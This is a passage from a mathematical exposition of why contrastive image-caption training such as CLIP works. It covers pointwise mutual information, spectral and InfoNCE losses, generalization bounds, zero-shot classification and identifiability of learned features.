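$$L_{\text{spec}}=-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\bigl[f(x)\cdot g(t)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[(f(x)\cdot g(t))^2\bigr]$$

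The first term rewards high dot products for true pairs, as InfoNCE does. The second penalizes large dot products, positive or negative, for independently drawn photographs and captions. A photograph $x$ and caption $t$ with dot product $s$ contribute $-2\,p(x,t)\,s+p(x)\,p(t)\,s^2$ to the loss, which is smallest when $s$ equals the density ratio $p(x,t)/(p(x)\,p(t))$. The spectral loss therefore fits this ratio, while InfoNCE fits its logarithm.

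Zhang and colleagues also prove a result for embeddings with too few dimensions to fit every entry. They divide each joint probability by $\sqrt{p(x)\,p(t)}$ and show that the loss equals, up to a constant, the total squared error in reproducing this normalized table. The loss can be estimated from random pairs, even though nobody could write the table down. The best $d$-dimensional solution keeps the $d$ strongest patterns of co-occurrence, which are the leading terms of the table's singular value decomposition (SVD). Minimizing the loss does not determine how the embedding rotates and scales these patterns.

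The dog and cat table has just two such patterns. If $q$ is the probability of a dog given the photograph and $r$ is the probability given the caption, the posterior formula simplifies to

$$\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}=1+(2q-1)(2r-1)$$

The first pattern is the constant 1, which appears in every such table and distinguishes nothing. The second is positive for dogs, negative for cats and zero for "pet". With the two equally common kinds of photograph above, the strengths of these patterns (the singular values) are 1 and about 0.48. In general, a hidden factor with $K$ values produces at most $K$ patterns under conditional independence, so $K$ dimensions are enough for the spectral loss, however many photographs there are.

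Singular vectors usually mix positive and negative numbers, but posterior probabilities can't be negative. To make individual dimensions easier to interpret, *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) requires the embeddings to be non-negative. It shows that the image-caption version of its loss is a factorization into two non-negative tables.

In practice, CLIP training minimizes the InfoNCE loss in small gradient steps. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk et al., 2023) analyzes these steps for linear encoders, which only multiply their input by a matrix. The analysis uses a matrix $S_\beta$, a weighted sum that adds the products of image and caption features from true pairs and subtracts those from mismatched pairs. Apart from a regularization term, each gradient step on the CLIP loss moves the encoders in the direction that would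 fit the leading singular vectors of $S_\beta$. The weights in the sum depend on the current encoders, so $S_\beta$ and its singular vectors change during training.

If the loss is linear instead, $S_\beta$ is the covariance between image features and caption features, so the method is close to canonical correlation analysis, which dates from 1936. Nakada and colleagues prove that training in this case recovers the shared features even when some captions belong to the wrong photographs, provided that a substantial share of the pairs are right. Random mismatches weaken the covariance without favouring any particular wrong direction. The result closely resembles the noisy-label calculation, but it assumes linear encoders and one-to-one matches, and neither assumption holds for CLIP trained on web captions.

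### The logarithm needs more room

The guarantee that $K$ dimensions are enough does not carry over to InfoNCE, because the logarithm of a simple table can be complicated. Write $a=2q-1$ and $b=2r-1$ in the dog and cat formula. Then

$$\log(1+ab)=ab-\frac{a^2b^2}{2}+\frac{a^3b^3}{3}-\cdots$$

Each term is a function of the photograph times a function of the caption, so each needs its own embedding dimension. If photographs and captions can have any degree of certainty, the series has infinitely many terms and no finite embedding reproduces the PMI exactly. The three captions in the example are too few to cause this, but real captions range from "dog" to "possibly a small dog, hard to tell".

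An approximation may be good enough. For the photograph with P(dog) = 0.9, three terms reproduce the PMI of all three captions to within about 0.05. The approximation gets worse when the photograph and the caption confidently contradict each other, because $ab$ is then near −1, where the logarithm tends to minus infinity.

Uesaka and colleagues described the limit using rank, the number of linearly independent rows in a table. With $d$-dimensional embeddings, the scores plus a constant form a table of rank at most $d+1$. A PMI table with more than $d+1$ photographs and more than $d+1$ captions can have a higher rank, and then some error is unavoidable. Uesaka and colleagues proposed representing each image or caption by a weighted set of points and comparing the sets with a nonlinear function. They proved that such scores can come as close to the PMI as desired.

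Their experiments suggest that the limit reduces accuracy only slightly in practice. After training on 3 million captioned images, average linear-probe accuracy over 13 data sets was 67.0% for ordinary CLIP and 69.0% for the better of two versions of the new method. With 12 million images, the figures were 77.9% and 79.1%. Part of the gain remained without the richer comparison. In a test on the smaller data set, point sets reached 67.4% with an ordinary dot product and 68.2% with a nonlinear comparison, and the dot-product version had slightly higher zero-shot accuracy.

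### What two encoders can represent

Stuart and Wolf proved in 2026 that, for two kinds of data, using separate encoders and a dot product does not in principle restrict what a model can represent, compared with a network that processes the photograph and the caption together. For any joint distribution with a density and finite mutual information, some pair of encoders approximates it to any desired accuracy. The proof uses the fact that a dot product is a sum of products, each a function of $x$ times a function of $t$. A classical theorem shows that such sums can approximate any continuous function of both.

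The theorem allows the embedding as many dimensions as it needs, which can be more than the data has. In one of the paper's examples, $x$ and $t$ are single numbers between −1 and 1, and their PMI is, up to a constant, $\cos(\pi(x-t))+\cos(2\pi(x-t))$. By the rule for the cosine of a difference, four features are enough for an exact fit: the sine and cosine of $\pi x$ and of $2\pi x$. With three or fewer, the error stays above a fixed level no matter how large the networks are, so each encoder has to turn its single number into four. Contrastive training therefore doesn't guarantee compression. If a few hundred dimensions are enough for photographs and captions, the reason must be how the two are related.

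With three or more kinds of data, such as video, sound and text, the usual method sums the similarities of all pairs. Stuart and Wolf prove that this sum can match every pairwise relationship at once but can't represent every joint distribution. For example, suppose two fair, independent coins take the values +1 and −1, and a third equals their product. Any two of the coins are independent, so every pairwise PMI is zero, yet any two determine the third. Their proof uses a distribution with the same kind of three-way interaction.

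The remedy, Hadamard-CLIP, multiplies the embeddings coordinate by coordinate and takes a weighted sum. The weights are learned, and this one extra vector is enough to restore the general guarantee. A search engine can still compute most of the product in advance. The usual method's weakness matters for queries that combine sources, such as finding a video from a sound and a sentence. It doesn't affect CLIP, which has only two sources, images and text.

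These are theorems about what suitable encoders could represent with unlimited data. They leave open whether training finds such encoders.

### Can a cosine represent PMI?

Bizeul and colleagues object that CLIP-style models can't be learning PMI, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1 and PMI has no such limits. Their argument concerns pairs of altered copies of one image. Two different images practically never produce the same altered copy, so the PMI between copies of different images is minus infinity. Between copies of the same image, it is positive, often 5 to 10. A plain dot product could cover a wider range of values than a cosine, yet models that use the cosine do better. They conclude that good features don't require the scores to equal PMI.

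The temperature is part of the answer because it widens the range of scores. At $\tau=0.07$, CLIP's scores range from about −14 to 14. With three or more kinds of scene, mismatched embeddings can't all point in opposite directions, but they can all be at right angles. A match can then score about 14 while every mismatch scores 0, which makes the ratio for a match 1.6 million times the ratio for a mismatch. That is enough to represent a hidden factor whose values each occur about once in a million scenes. Stuart and Wolf also prove their two-encoder theorem for embeddings of length 1, provided training can adjust the temperature.

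The infinities are also less of a problem for captions. One caption can fit many photographs, so fewer combinations are strictly impossible. When a combination is impossible, a very low finite score still gives the wrong caption a probability close to zero, so the loss is almost the same as with a score of minus infinity.

These replies show that a cosine can come close enough to PMI, but they don't explain why it works better than the dot product, which can come at least as close. That part of the objection still holds: being able to fit PMI more closely doesn't by itself make the features better.

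### Better estimates of mutual information, worse features

An early explanation of contrastive learning was that it maximizes the mutual information between the two embeddings. InfoNCE does give a lower bound on mutual information, equal to $\log N$ minus the loss. But *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) left open whether maximizing mutual information was a better goal than other ways of learning without labels. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) then gave strong evidence that mutual information can't be the explanation.

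One experiment paired the top and bottom halves of each image of a handwritten digit, then tested how well a linear classifier could recognize the digit from the embedding of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels was right about 85% of the time.

The first experiment used encoders that were invertible by design. An invertible encoder loses no information, so the mutual information was at its maximum before training and could not change. Training still improved the classifier's accuracy. The researchers also trained invertible encoders to make classification hard, and the classifier did worse on their outputs than on raw pixels, although the mutual information was maximal in both cases. Similarly, a compressed image file contains everything in the picture, but a linear classifier can do little with the compressed bits.

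The second experiment compared three functions for turning two embeddings into a score: a small neural network, a dot product taken after transforming each embedding separately, and a bilinear formula (a dot product with a matrix of weights in between). On the second of two bounds tested, the network gave the tightest estimate of mutual information, but its features were barely better than raw pixels. The bilinear formula had the loosest estimate and the best features.

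Neither result contradicts the PMI derivation, which concerns the score of every combination and not just the average score. A dot product can match the PMI only if the embeddings are arranged correctly, with photographs that share a posterior in the same place. A neural network can compute the same scores from embeddings in almost any arrangement, if they contain the necessary information. The loss therefore constrains the embeddings less when the scoring function is more flexible. Tschannen and colleagues reach a similar view by noting that InfoNCE with a dot product is nearly the same as an older loss from metric learning, a field that trains networks so that distances between embeddings reflect similarity.

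The third experiment is harder to explain. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one until both reached the same value of the bound. The convolutional network's features were clearly better, even though both networks reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels. The chosen values were below the bound's maximum, so a theory of the loss's minimum does not cover this case, but real training also stops before reaching the minimum.

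### PMI and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies the PMI result to models that never see an image paired with a caption. It proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of the world, and suggests PMI as one possible end point.

Their argument starts with an idealized world of discrete events, where each event produces exactly one image and one text, and either one identifies the event. One model is trained only on images, with images from nearby moments as its true pairs, and another is trained the same way on texts. By the derivation above, each ends up with dot products equal to the PMI of its observations, plus a constant. (A smoothness condition on the world ensures that a single encoder can achieve this.) Two images occur together exactly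 as often as the corresponding texts do, so the PMI values are the same. The two models therefore have the same similarities, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

Huh and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They computed PMI from how often colours occur together in small photographs and used it to place the colours in a space. The layout roughly matched the one in language models trained only on text, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour.

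For whole images, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The score is the share of a picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model whose captions are also nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. This is also a weak test of the PMI argument, because the language models learn by predicting text, not by the contrastive method that the argument assumes.

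The assumption that observations lose no information is false for captions. In the dog and cat example, "pet" could describe either animal, so no text model can tell from that word which one the photograph shows. Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their data share. They tested this by having a language model shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths. As expected, embeddings of the longer descriptions agreed better with the vision models' embeddings of the same images.

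## Why do the learned features classify images with few or no labels?

Suppose the shared factor is a category, such as a bird's species. At the minimum of the loss, a photograph's scores depend only on its posterior probabilities for the species. A linear probe then needs few labels, because the embedding already separates the species and the probe only has to learn which name goes with each. This argument assumes perfect training and conditional independence, neither of which holds for CLIP. Several theorems show how much of the argument still holds under weaker assumptions.

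### Pairs from the same class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, analysed pairs of photographs from the same hidden class. The class is chosen at random and the two photographs are drawn from it independently, so they are exactly conditionally independent given the class. The negative comes from a second random class, which may be the same as the first.

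The encoder $f$ is then tested with labels, by how well a linear classifier can use its embeddings to tell two different random classes apart. The theorem is about a very simple linear classifier, the mean classifier. It averages the embeddings of each class $c$ into a vector $\mu_c$, and assigns a photograph $x$ to the class with the larger $f(x)\cdot\mu_c$.

For a photograph $x$, its partner $x^+$ and a negative $x^-$, the contrastive loss is

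$$\ell\bigl(f(x)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\bigr), \qquad \ell(v)=\log_2(1+e^{-v})$$

This is InfoNCE with two candidates, measured in bits, so a coin flip costs 1. Let $L_{\text{con}}$ be its average. Let $L_{\text{class}}$ be the average loss of the mean classifier, which has the two class means in place of $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$. If $\kappa$ is the probability that two random classes coincide, then

$$L_{\text{class}}(f)\le\frac{L_{\text{con}}(f)-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

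The proof treats the partner and the negative as noisy versions of their class averages. Because $\ell$ is convex, noise in its argument can only raise its average, so replacing both photographs with their class means lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The two classes differ with probability $1-\kappa$, and the loss is then that of the mean classifier. They coincide with probability $\kappa$, in which case the two means cancel and the loss is exactly 1. So $L_{\text{con}}$ is at least $(1-\kappa)L_{\text{class}}+\kappa$, which rearranges to the bound. With 1,000 equally common classes, $\kappa$ is 0.001, and a contrastive loss of 0.2 limits the classification loss to just under 0.2.

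A second version of the theorem deals with finite data and separates out the collisions. For the trained encoder $\hat f$ and any other encoder $f$ that the network could have represented,

$$L_{\text{class}}(\hat f)\le L_{\text{diff}}(f)+C\,\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,s(f)+\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\,\text{Gen}_M$$

The first term is the contrastive loss of $f$ when the negative comes from a different class. In the second term, $s(f)$ measures how widely $f$ spreads the photographs of a single class, and $C$ is a constant. The third term is the error from training on only $M$ examples, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{M}$ and grows with the flexibility of the network. The bound is useful if some available encoder separates the classes and keeps the photographs within each class close together.

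Contrastive training can produce a useless encoder even when another available encoder separates the classes perfectly. In one of the paper's examples, only two encoders are available. The first maps every photograph to the same point. The second separates two classes perfectly along one direction but scatters each class widely along another. A linear classifier could ignore the scatter by giving that direction no weight, but the dot product in the contrastive loss includes it, so training produces the first encoder.

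The experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and paired images with the same label, so the model's assumptions held by construction. On two-class tests, the mean classifier was 92.0% accurate, and 90.6% accurate when it computed each class average from only five labelled images. The same classifier reached 95.9% on the features of a network trained with labels. On the full 100-class task, accuracy fell to 36.9% for contrastive features with a trained linear layer and 69.9% for the label-trained network with class means. The one-negative theorem covers average performance on pairs of classes, and good performance there doesn't imply good performance on all classes at once. With a tenth of the labels, however, the contrastive features beat a network trained on those labels alone by almost 4 percentage points on the 100-class task.

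### When a negative belongs to the right class

With 1,000 equally common classes and a batch of 32,768 pairs, each photograph is compared with about 33 captions from other photographs of its class. When Arora and colleagues extended their bound to $k$ negatives, the factor $1/(1-\kappa)$ became $1/(1-\kappa_k)$, where $\kappa_k$ is the chance that at least one negative shares the photograph's class, and the spread term gained a factor of $k$.

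| Negatives | Chance that at least one shares the class | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 32,767 | almost exactly 100% | 170 trillion |

The bound guarantees nothing at CLIP's batch size. Arora and colleagues suspected that this reflected a real problem with using many negatives. In their experiments, adding negatives beyond a certain number stopped helping and seemed to do harm.

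However, the best possible scores don't change with the batch size, since PMI already accounts for false negatives. False negatives instead raise the lowest achievable loss. Suppose that a photograph and caption share only the class, and that it can be identified with certainty from either one. The best model then divides the probability equally among the captions of the right class, which gives a loss of about 3.5, compared with 10.4 for guessing among all 32,768 captions. The 2019 bound measures the loss from zero, so it counts this 3.5 as possible classification error even though the encoder is perfect.

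False negatives can still do harm when training doesn't reach that optimum. A rigid encoder may be unable to bring a class together, as in the scatter example. A very flexible encoder could instead split a class apart. Most photographs in a real data set have only one caption, so the encoder could lower its training loss by learning to tell individual herons apart.

Later bounds are more favourable to using many negatives. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* that the error term in the 2019 analysis grows in proportion to the number of negatives $m$. A 2023 analysis by Lei and colleagues reduced this to $\log m$, and Li and colleagues obtained a bound that shrinks as $m$ grows. They compare the training loss with an ideal loss that contrasts each photograph with all possible captions, and a larger sample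 of negatives estimates this ideal loss better. If $n$ photographs share the same $m$ negatives, the error falls like $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$.

They then trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million pairs, drawing the negatives from a random subset that ranged from 1% of the data to all of it. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and image-caption matching improved with more negatives, then levelled off. The number of negatives at which they levelled off grew faster than the square root of the number of pairs but somewhat slower than the number of pairs itself, roughly as the theory for shared negatives predicts.

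I put more weight on the experiment than on the bound. The bound's $1/\sqrt m$ term includes a factor of $e^{4B/\tau}$, where $B$ is the largest possible similarity. With cosine similarity ($B = 1$) and a temperature of $\tau = 0.07$, this factor is more than $10^{24}$. The proof also assumes that the negatives are independent of the pairs, but CLIP takes its negatives from the same batch as the pairs.

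### Without conditional independence

Arora's model fits two crops of one photograph badly, because they share much more than the species. Tosh and colleagues assume redundancy instead, which makes it nearly optimal to infer the caption from the photograph and then the label $y$ from the inferred caption. Written out, this two-step prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid t]\;\big|\;x\,\bigr]=\sum_t p(t)\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid t]\;\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

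The two-step prediction depends on the photograph only through its density ratios, and the weight on each ratio is the same for every photograph, so the prediction is a linear function of the ratios. If we describe a photograph by its ratios with $m$ randomly chosen captions, some linear function of those $m$ numbers approximates the two-step prediction with a squared error that falls like $1/m$. If a hidden factor with $K$ values links photograph and caption, the $K$ posterior probabilities of those values given the photograph are enough.

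Training never uses $y$, so the guarantee covers every label for which the pair is redundant. But the guarantee weakens quickly if training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. For a version of the loss that trains the model to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, the proof multiplies the excess loss by $(1+g)^4$, where $g$ is the largest density ratio. With 1,000 equally common classes, $g$ can reach 1,000, so the factor can reach about a trillion.

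*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) treats all possible crops (and other altered copies) of all possible photographs as points in a graph, without assuming conditional independence or redundancy between two sources. The strength of the connection between two points is the probability that both come from the same photograph. Two photographs of very different French bulldogs may have no crop in common, but a chain of photographs of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. Connections between photographs of dogs and photographs of cats are very rare.

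Two numbers describe the graph. The first, $\alpha$, is the error rate of a classifier that sees a single crop, and it is small if crops from different classes rarely look the same. For the second, split the points into $j$ groups and find the share of each group's connections that lead outside it. Then $\rho_j$ is the largest of these shares, under the split that keeps it as small as possible. For an embedding with $d$ dimensions, at least twice the number of classes, the minimizer of the spectral loss satisfies

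$$\text{linear-probe error}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}^{\,2}}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose that the crops form 100 natural clusters. A split into 100 groups might cut almost no connections, but a split into 101 has to cut through a cluster. With 202 dimensions or more, $\rho$ is therefore not tiny, and the error is small as long as $\alpha$ is much smaller than $\rho^2$. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001 and $\rho$ is 0.1, for example, the ratio is 0.01. The classes can also be coarser than the clusters, so that each breed forms a cluster and the label is "dog".

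The same idea can be described as a random walk that moves from one crop to another crop of the same photograph, then to a crop of a different photograph that could also have produced the second crop, and so on. The bound is good if the walk's position within the class stops depending on where it started long before the walk enters another class. Captions can make the walk much shorter, because two very different heron photographs are connected if the same caption could belong to both.

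HaoChen and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs meet these conditions, but $\rho$ describes the whole population of possible images and is hard to measure. The theorem also requires a network that can represent the minimizer. With such a network, the number of labelled examples only has to grow in proportion to $d$, which helps explain why few labels are enough. A linear classifier has 150,528 weights per class on the raw pixels of a 224 by 224 colour image, but 512 on a 512-number embedding.

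### What pairs leave undetermined

None of these results recovers the classes themselves. Let $U$ be a table with one row of (scaled) class posteriors per photograph, and $V$ the same for captions. The table of density ratios is then $UV^\top$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$UV^\top=(UA)\,(VA^{-\top})^\top$$

so mixing the photographs' columns with $A$ and undoing the mixture on the caption side gives exactly the same co-occurrences. If the table has full rank, pairs determine the span of the posteriors, meaning the set of all their weighted sums, but not which of those sums are the classes.

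Requiring the numbers to be valid probabilities narrows the possibilities but doesn't always leave only one. In the example with dogs, cats and pets, the photographs had a P(dog) of 0.9 or 0.1, and dog scenes had the caption "dog" with probability 0.6 and "cat" with probability 0.1. Suppose instead that every photograph shows its animal with certainty, and that the caption probabilities are 0.55 and 0.15. In the original version, a photograph with a P(dog) of 0.9 has the caption "dog" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, the same as a dog photograph in the new version. All the other frequencies also agree, so no number of pairs can show whether the ambiguity comes from the photographs or the captions.

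The ambiguity shrinks when classes hardly overlap. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* shows that non-negative embeddings can recover the class features, up to their order and scale, when the two members of each pair are drawn independently from the same class.

A third observation can settle the question even when classes overlap. Each photograph scores +1 if it is of the mostly-dog kind and −1 otherwise, and each caption scores +1 for "dog", −1 for "cat" and 0 for "pet". Let $a$ be the average product of the photograph's score and the true animal (+1 for a dog, −1 for a cat), and $b$ the same for the caption. Under conditional independence, the average product of the two scores is $ab$. Here it is 0.4, which fits both $a=0.8$, $b=0.5$ (the original version) and $a=1$, $b=0.4$ (the rival).

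Suppose that each scene also comes with a sound recording, which suggests the right animal 80% of the time, independently of the rest. Its agreement with the animal is $c=0.6$. Then we can also measure $ac=0.48$ and $bc=0.30$, which gives

$$a^2=\frac{(ab)(ac)}{bc}=\frac{0.4\times0.48}{0.30}=0.64$$

and so $a=0.8$. The rival would need $c$ to be 0.48 to fit the photographs and 0.75 to fit the captions. Only the sign remains open, since nothing in the data says which animal to call "dog".

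*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) proves the general result that three conditionally independent views determine the classes, up to their order, under conditions on rank. It is sufficient that every class occurs and that, within each view, no class's distribution of observations is a weighted sum of the others'. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar et al., 2014) gives practical algorithms based on this type of result. CLIP has only two views, and a second caption of the same photograph would hardly be a conditionally independent third, because both writers respond to the same scenery.

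A linear probe doesn't need the classes in separate coordinates. If the weights $w$ classify the embeddings $u$ correctly, then $A^{-1}w$ does the same for the mixed embeddings $uA$, because $(uA)(A^{-1}w)=uw$. HaoChen and colleagues add that rescaling each embedding by its own positive factor doesn't change the predictions either, since it multiplies all of that photograph's class scores equally. The best linear probe is therefore equally accurate for every choice of $A$. Distances between embeddings change, so the argument doesn't apply to nearest-neighbour tests. With very few labels, a badly stretched embedding could also make a good probe harder to find.

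### Classifying with a sentence

Zero-shot classification needs no labels because the text encoder produces the weights of a linear classifier from descriptions of the classes, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes. Each training step trains the model on the same kind of task, with 32,768 "classes" that have one image each.

To see what such a classifier computes, suppose that a prompt $t_c$, such as "a photo of a heron", behaves like a caption that the class caused. That means it is independent of the photograph given the class, and leaves no doubt about which class it describes. In the posterior formula for the density ratio, $P(z\mid t_c)$ is then 1 for class $c$ and 0 for every other class, which leaves

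$$\frac{p(x,t_c)}{p(x)\,p(t_c)}=\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c)}$$

At the minimum of the loss, ranking the prompts by score therefore ranks the classes by $P(c\mid x)/P(c)$. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as ranking them by $p(x\mid c)$, how typical the photograph is of each class. The top-ranked class can differ from the most probable one when some classes are more common than others.

Suppose that herons appear in 1% of the training pairs and bitterns, a related bird, in 0.1%. If a blurred photograph shows a heron with probability 0.8 and a bittern with probability 0.2, dividing each probability by the class's frequency $P(c)$ gives 80 for heron and 200 for bittern. A perfectly trained CLIP therefore classifies the photograph as a bittern, although a heron is four times as likely. If the two birds were equally common in the test set, "bittern" would be the better answer, with a 71% probability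 of being correct. ImageNet's test set has the same number of images in each class, so dividing by $P(c)$ is appropriate there. In a collection with realistic frequencies, adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score corrects for this division.

The wording matters because real prompts can be ambiguous. "A photo of a crane" could describe a bird or a machine. Suppose a photograph shows a crane (the bird) with probability 0.6 and a heron with probability 0.4, and each bird appears in 0.1% of scenes. If the crane prompt means the bird only half the time, its ratio is 0.5 × 0.6/0.001 = 300, which is lower than the heron prompt's 0.4/0.001 = 400. Adding "a type of bird" raises the crane prompt's ratio to 600 and corrects the answer.

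A prompt can also carry information beyond the class. If people write "a photo of a heron" mostly under close-ups, the prompt will score too low for a heron in the distance. Averaging several prompts reduces such effects. Uesaka and colleagues proved a bound for a classifier that does this. It assigns each class a set of captions, uses their average embedding as the class's weights, and adds the logarithm of the set's frequency, which cancels the division by $P(c)$. If the scores equal PMI up to a constant, two quantities limit how far the classifier's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible. The first is the mismatch between the true class probabilities and the probabilities that the photograph's caption falls in each set. The second is how much captions within a set still depend on the photograph. If the learned scores are off by at most $\Delta$, the loss rises by at most $2\Delta$.

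Uesaka and colleagues argue that both quantities are small for stock prompts, which differ only in the class name and contain little else about the image. Their argument is more convincing for the second quantity than for the first. People are more likely to mention a bittern in a picture than a pigeon, so a word's frequency in captions can be a poor guide to how often the thing itself appears. CLIP's usual procedure also leaves out the frequency term.

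Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, similarly divide the error into prompt bias and residual dependence. Prompt bias arises when the prompts are poor substitutes for the captions that would accompany a class. Residual dependence is the information a photograph still gives about the class once the caption is known. If photographs labelled "bittern" are captioned "bird", better prompts can't remove the error from residual dependence.

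### How close to the minimum is close enough?

In practice, training ends with the loss above its minimum, so a useful guarantee has to hold there too. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP*, analysed how images and captions become aligned and what this implies for zero-shot accuracy. Uesaka and colleagues note that this analysis accounts for unintended matches among the negatives. The analysis also led to a modified training method that did better than CLIP on standard tests.

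A low loss over the class prompts implies high accuracy. If $r$ wrong classes score at least as high as the right one, the right class gets a probability of at most $1/(1+r)$, and the loss on that photograph is at least $\log(1+r)$. If the average loss is $L$, this can happen for at most a fraction $L/\log(1+r)$ of photographs. With $L=0.1$, at most 14% of the answers are wrong, and the right class is missing from the top five at most 5.6% of the time. False negatives aren't a problem here, because a zero-shot test has only one prompt (or one averaged prompt) per class. It is harder to show that a low loss on captions implies a low loss on the prompts.

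*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin and colleagues, 2025) approaches this question through sufficiency. A summary of data is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. The embedding $f(x)$ of an image $x$ is therefore sufficient for the caption $t$ if $p(t\mid f(x))=p(t\mid x)$. The paper proves that encoders whose loss is near the minimum are approximately sufficient.

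The reason is visible in the loss. The scores $S$ define a prediction $q(t\mid x)$, proportional to $p(t)\exp S(x,t)$. For large batches, the image-to-caption loss exceeds its minimum by

$$L(S)-L_{\min}=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(t\mid x)\,\big\|\,q(t\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on the right is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one, and is zero only if the two distributions agree. The prediction $q$ uses the photograph only through its embedding, so if the excess loss is $\varepsilon$, the embedding has lost at most $\varepsilon$ of the photograph's information about the caption. The same bound applies to predicting a label from the inferred caption, if the label depends on the photograph only through the caption. Unlike Tosh's bound, this one doesn't multiply the excess loss by a huge factor.

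Oko and colleagues study how many pairs such training needs by assuming that a hierarchy of hidden variables generates both images and text. In that model, transformers can efficiently approximate the necessary functions by imitating belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the hierarchy. This lets them prove guarantees for a finite number of pairs, which they support with simulations. The guarantees depend on this model, and photographs and web captions may not resemble it.

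*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Lin and Mei, 2025) extends the idea to other measures of divergence and to SimCLR, which contrasts altered copies of single images. Accuracy on a later task then depends on how sufficient the encoder is and how much the alterations disturb the answer. For example, a crop that cuts off the heron's head may remove the information needed to classify the image.

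Li and colleagues proved in 2026 that the contrastive loss is statistically consistent for retrieval. They measure how often a photograph's own caption scores higher than a random one. As the loss approaches its minimum, this frequency approaches the best that any scoring function could achieve. If the loss exceeds its minimum by $\varepsilon$ (in the units of InfoNCE), the frequency is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best, so an excess of 0.005 lowers it by at most 10 percentage points. The result already allows for false negatives, because the random captions include them.

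All these guarantees concern averages over the training distribution, so they can hold even if a model misses a rare distinction. Suppose one pair in a thousand shows either a heron or an egret. Telling the two apart can lower the loss on those pairs by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the average loss by at most 0.0007. A model could therefore be within 0.0007 of the minimum average loss and still be unable to tell herons from egrets.

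## Which shared properties are recovered, and how exactly?

Many properties shared by a pair are continuous, such as a bird's position in the frame, its apparent size and the direction it faces. An embedding could store position and size as two separate numbers, as two numbers that each combine both properties, or in a form so complicated that only a complex decoder could recover either one.

For an encoder, identifiability means that, with unlimited data and perfect training, every minimizer of the loss recovers the same hidden variable, up to a stated ambiguity. Three grades matter here:

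| Grade | What the embedding contains | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by factor | One coordinate for each factor | The order of the coordinates, and the sign and scale of each |
| Up to rotation | The factors multiplied by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) | The direction of the axes |
| By block | An invertible function of all the shared factors together | The arrangement within the block |

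Suppose the factors are a horizontal position $a$ and a size $b$. Recovery up to rotation might give the coordinates $0.8a-0.6b$ and $0.6a+0.8b$. Neither coordinate equals $a$, but 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second is exactly $a$, so a linear probe can find it.

Recovery by block, called block-identifiability, is a weaker guarantee. It means only that the embedding contains all the shared factors and nothing else. If the shared factors are $a$ and $b$, the embedding $(a,\ b+10a^2)$ qualifies because both can be computed from it, but a linear probe would have trouble finding $b$.

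### When every factor varies a little

Continuous factors can't in general be identified from photographs alone, but Gresele and colleagues showed in 2019 that a second view can make them identifiable. In their setting, as Daunhawer and colleagues describe it, the hidden factors are independent of one another and a different function generates each view. Contrastive learning can then recover each factor individually, as long as the views share a signal but otherwise differ enough.

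Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved a result for the InfoNCE loss itself. Both members of a pair are images from the same generator, and every factor may change between them. The direction in which a bird faces is a convenient example, since each direction is a point on a sphere. Suppose that all directions are equally common, and that a second photograph, taken a moment later, shows the bird facing in a direction $\tilde z$ close to the first direction $z$:

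$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\ \propto\ \exp(\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z)$$

This is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. The larger $\kappa$ is, the less the bird turns between photographs.

The result follows from the scores that minimize InfoNCE. Since all directions are equally common, the density ratio of two photographs is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,z\cdot\tilde z)$, and their PMI is $\kappa\,z\cdot\tilde z$ plus a constant. At the minimum, the score equals the PMI up to a constant, so

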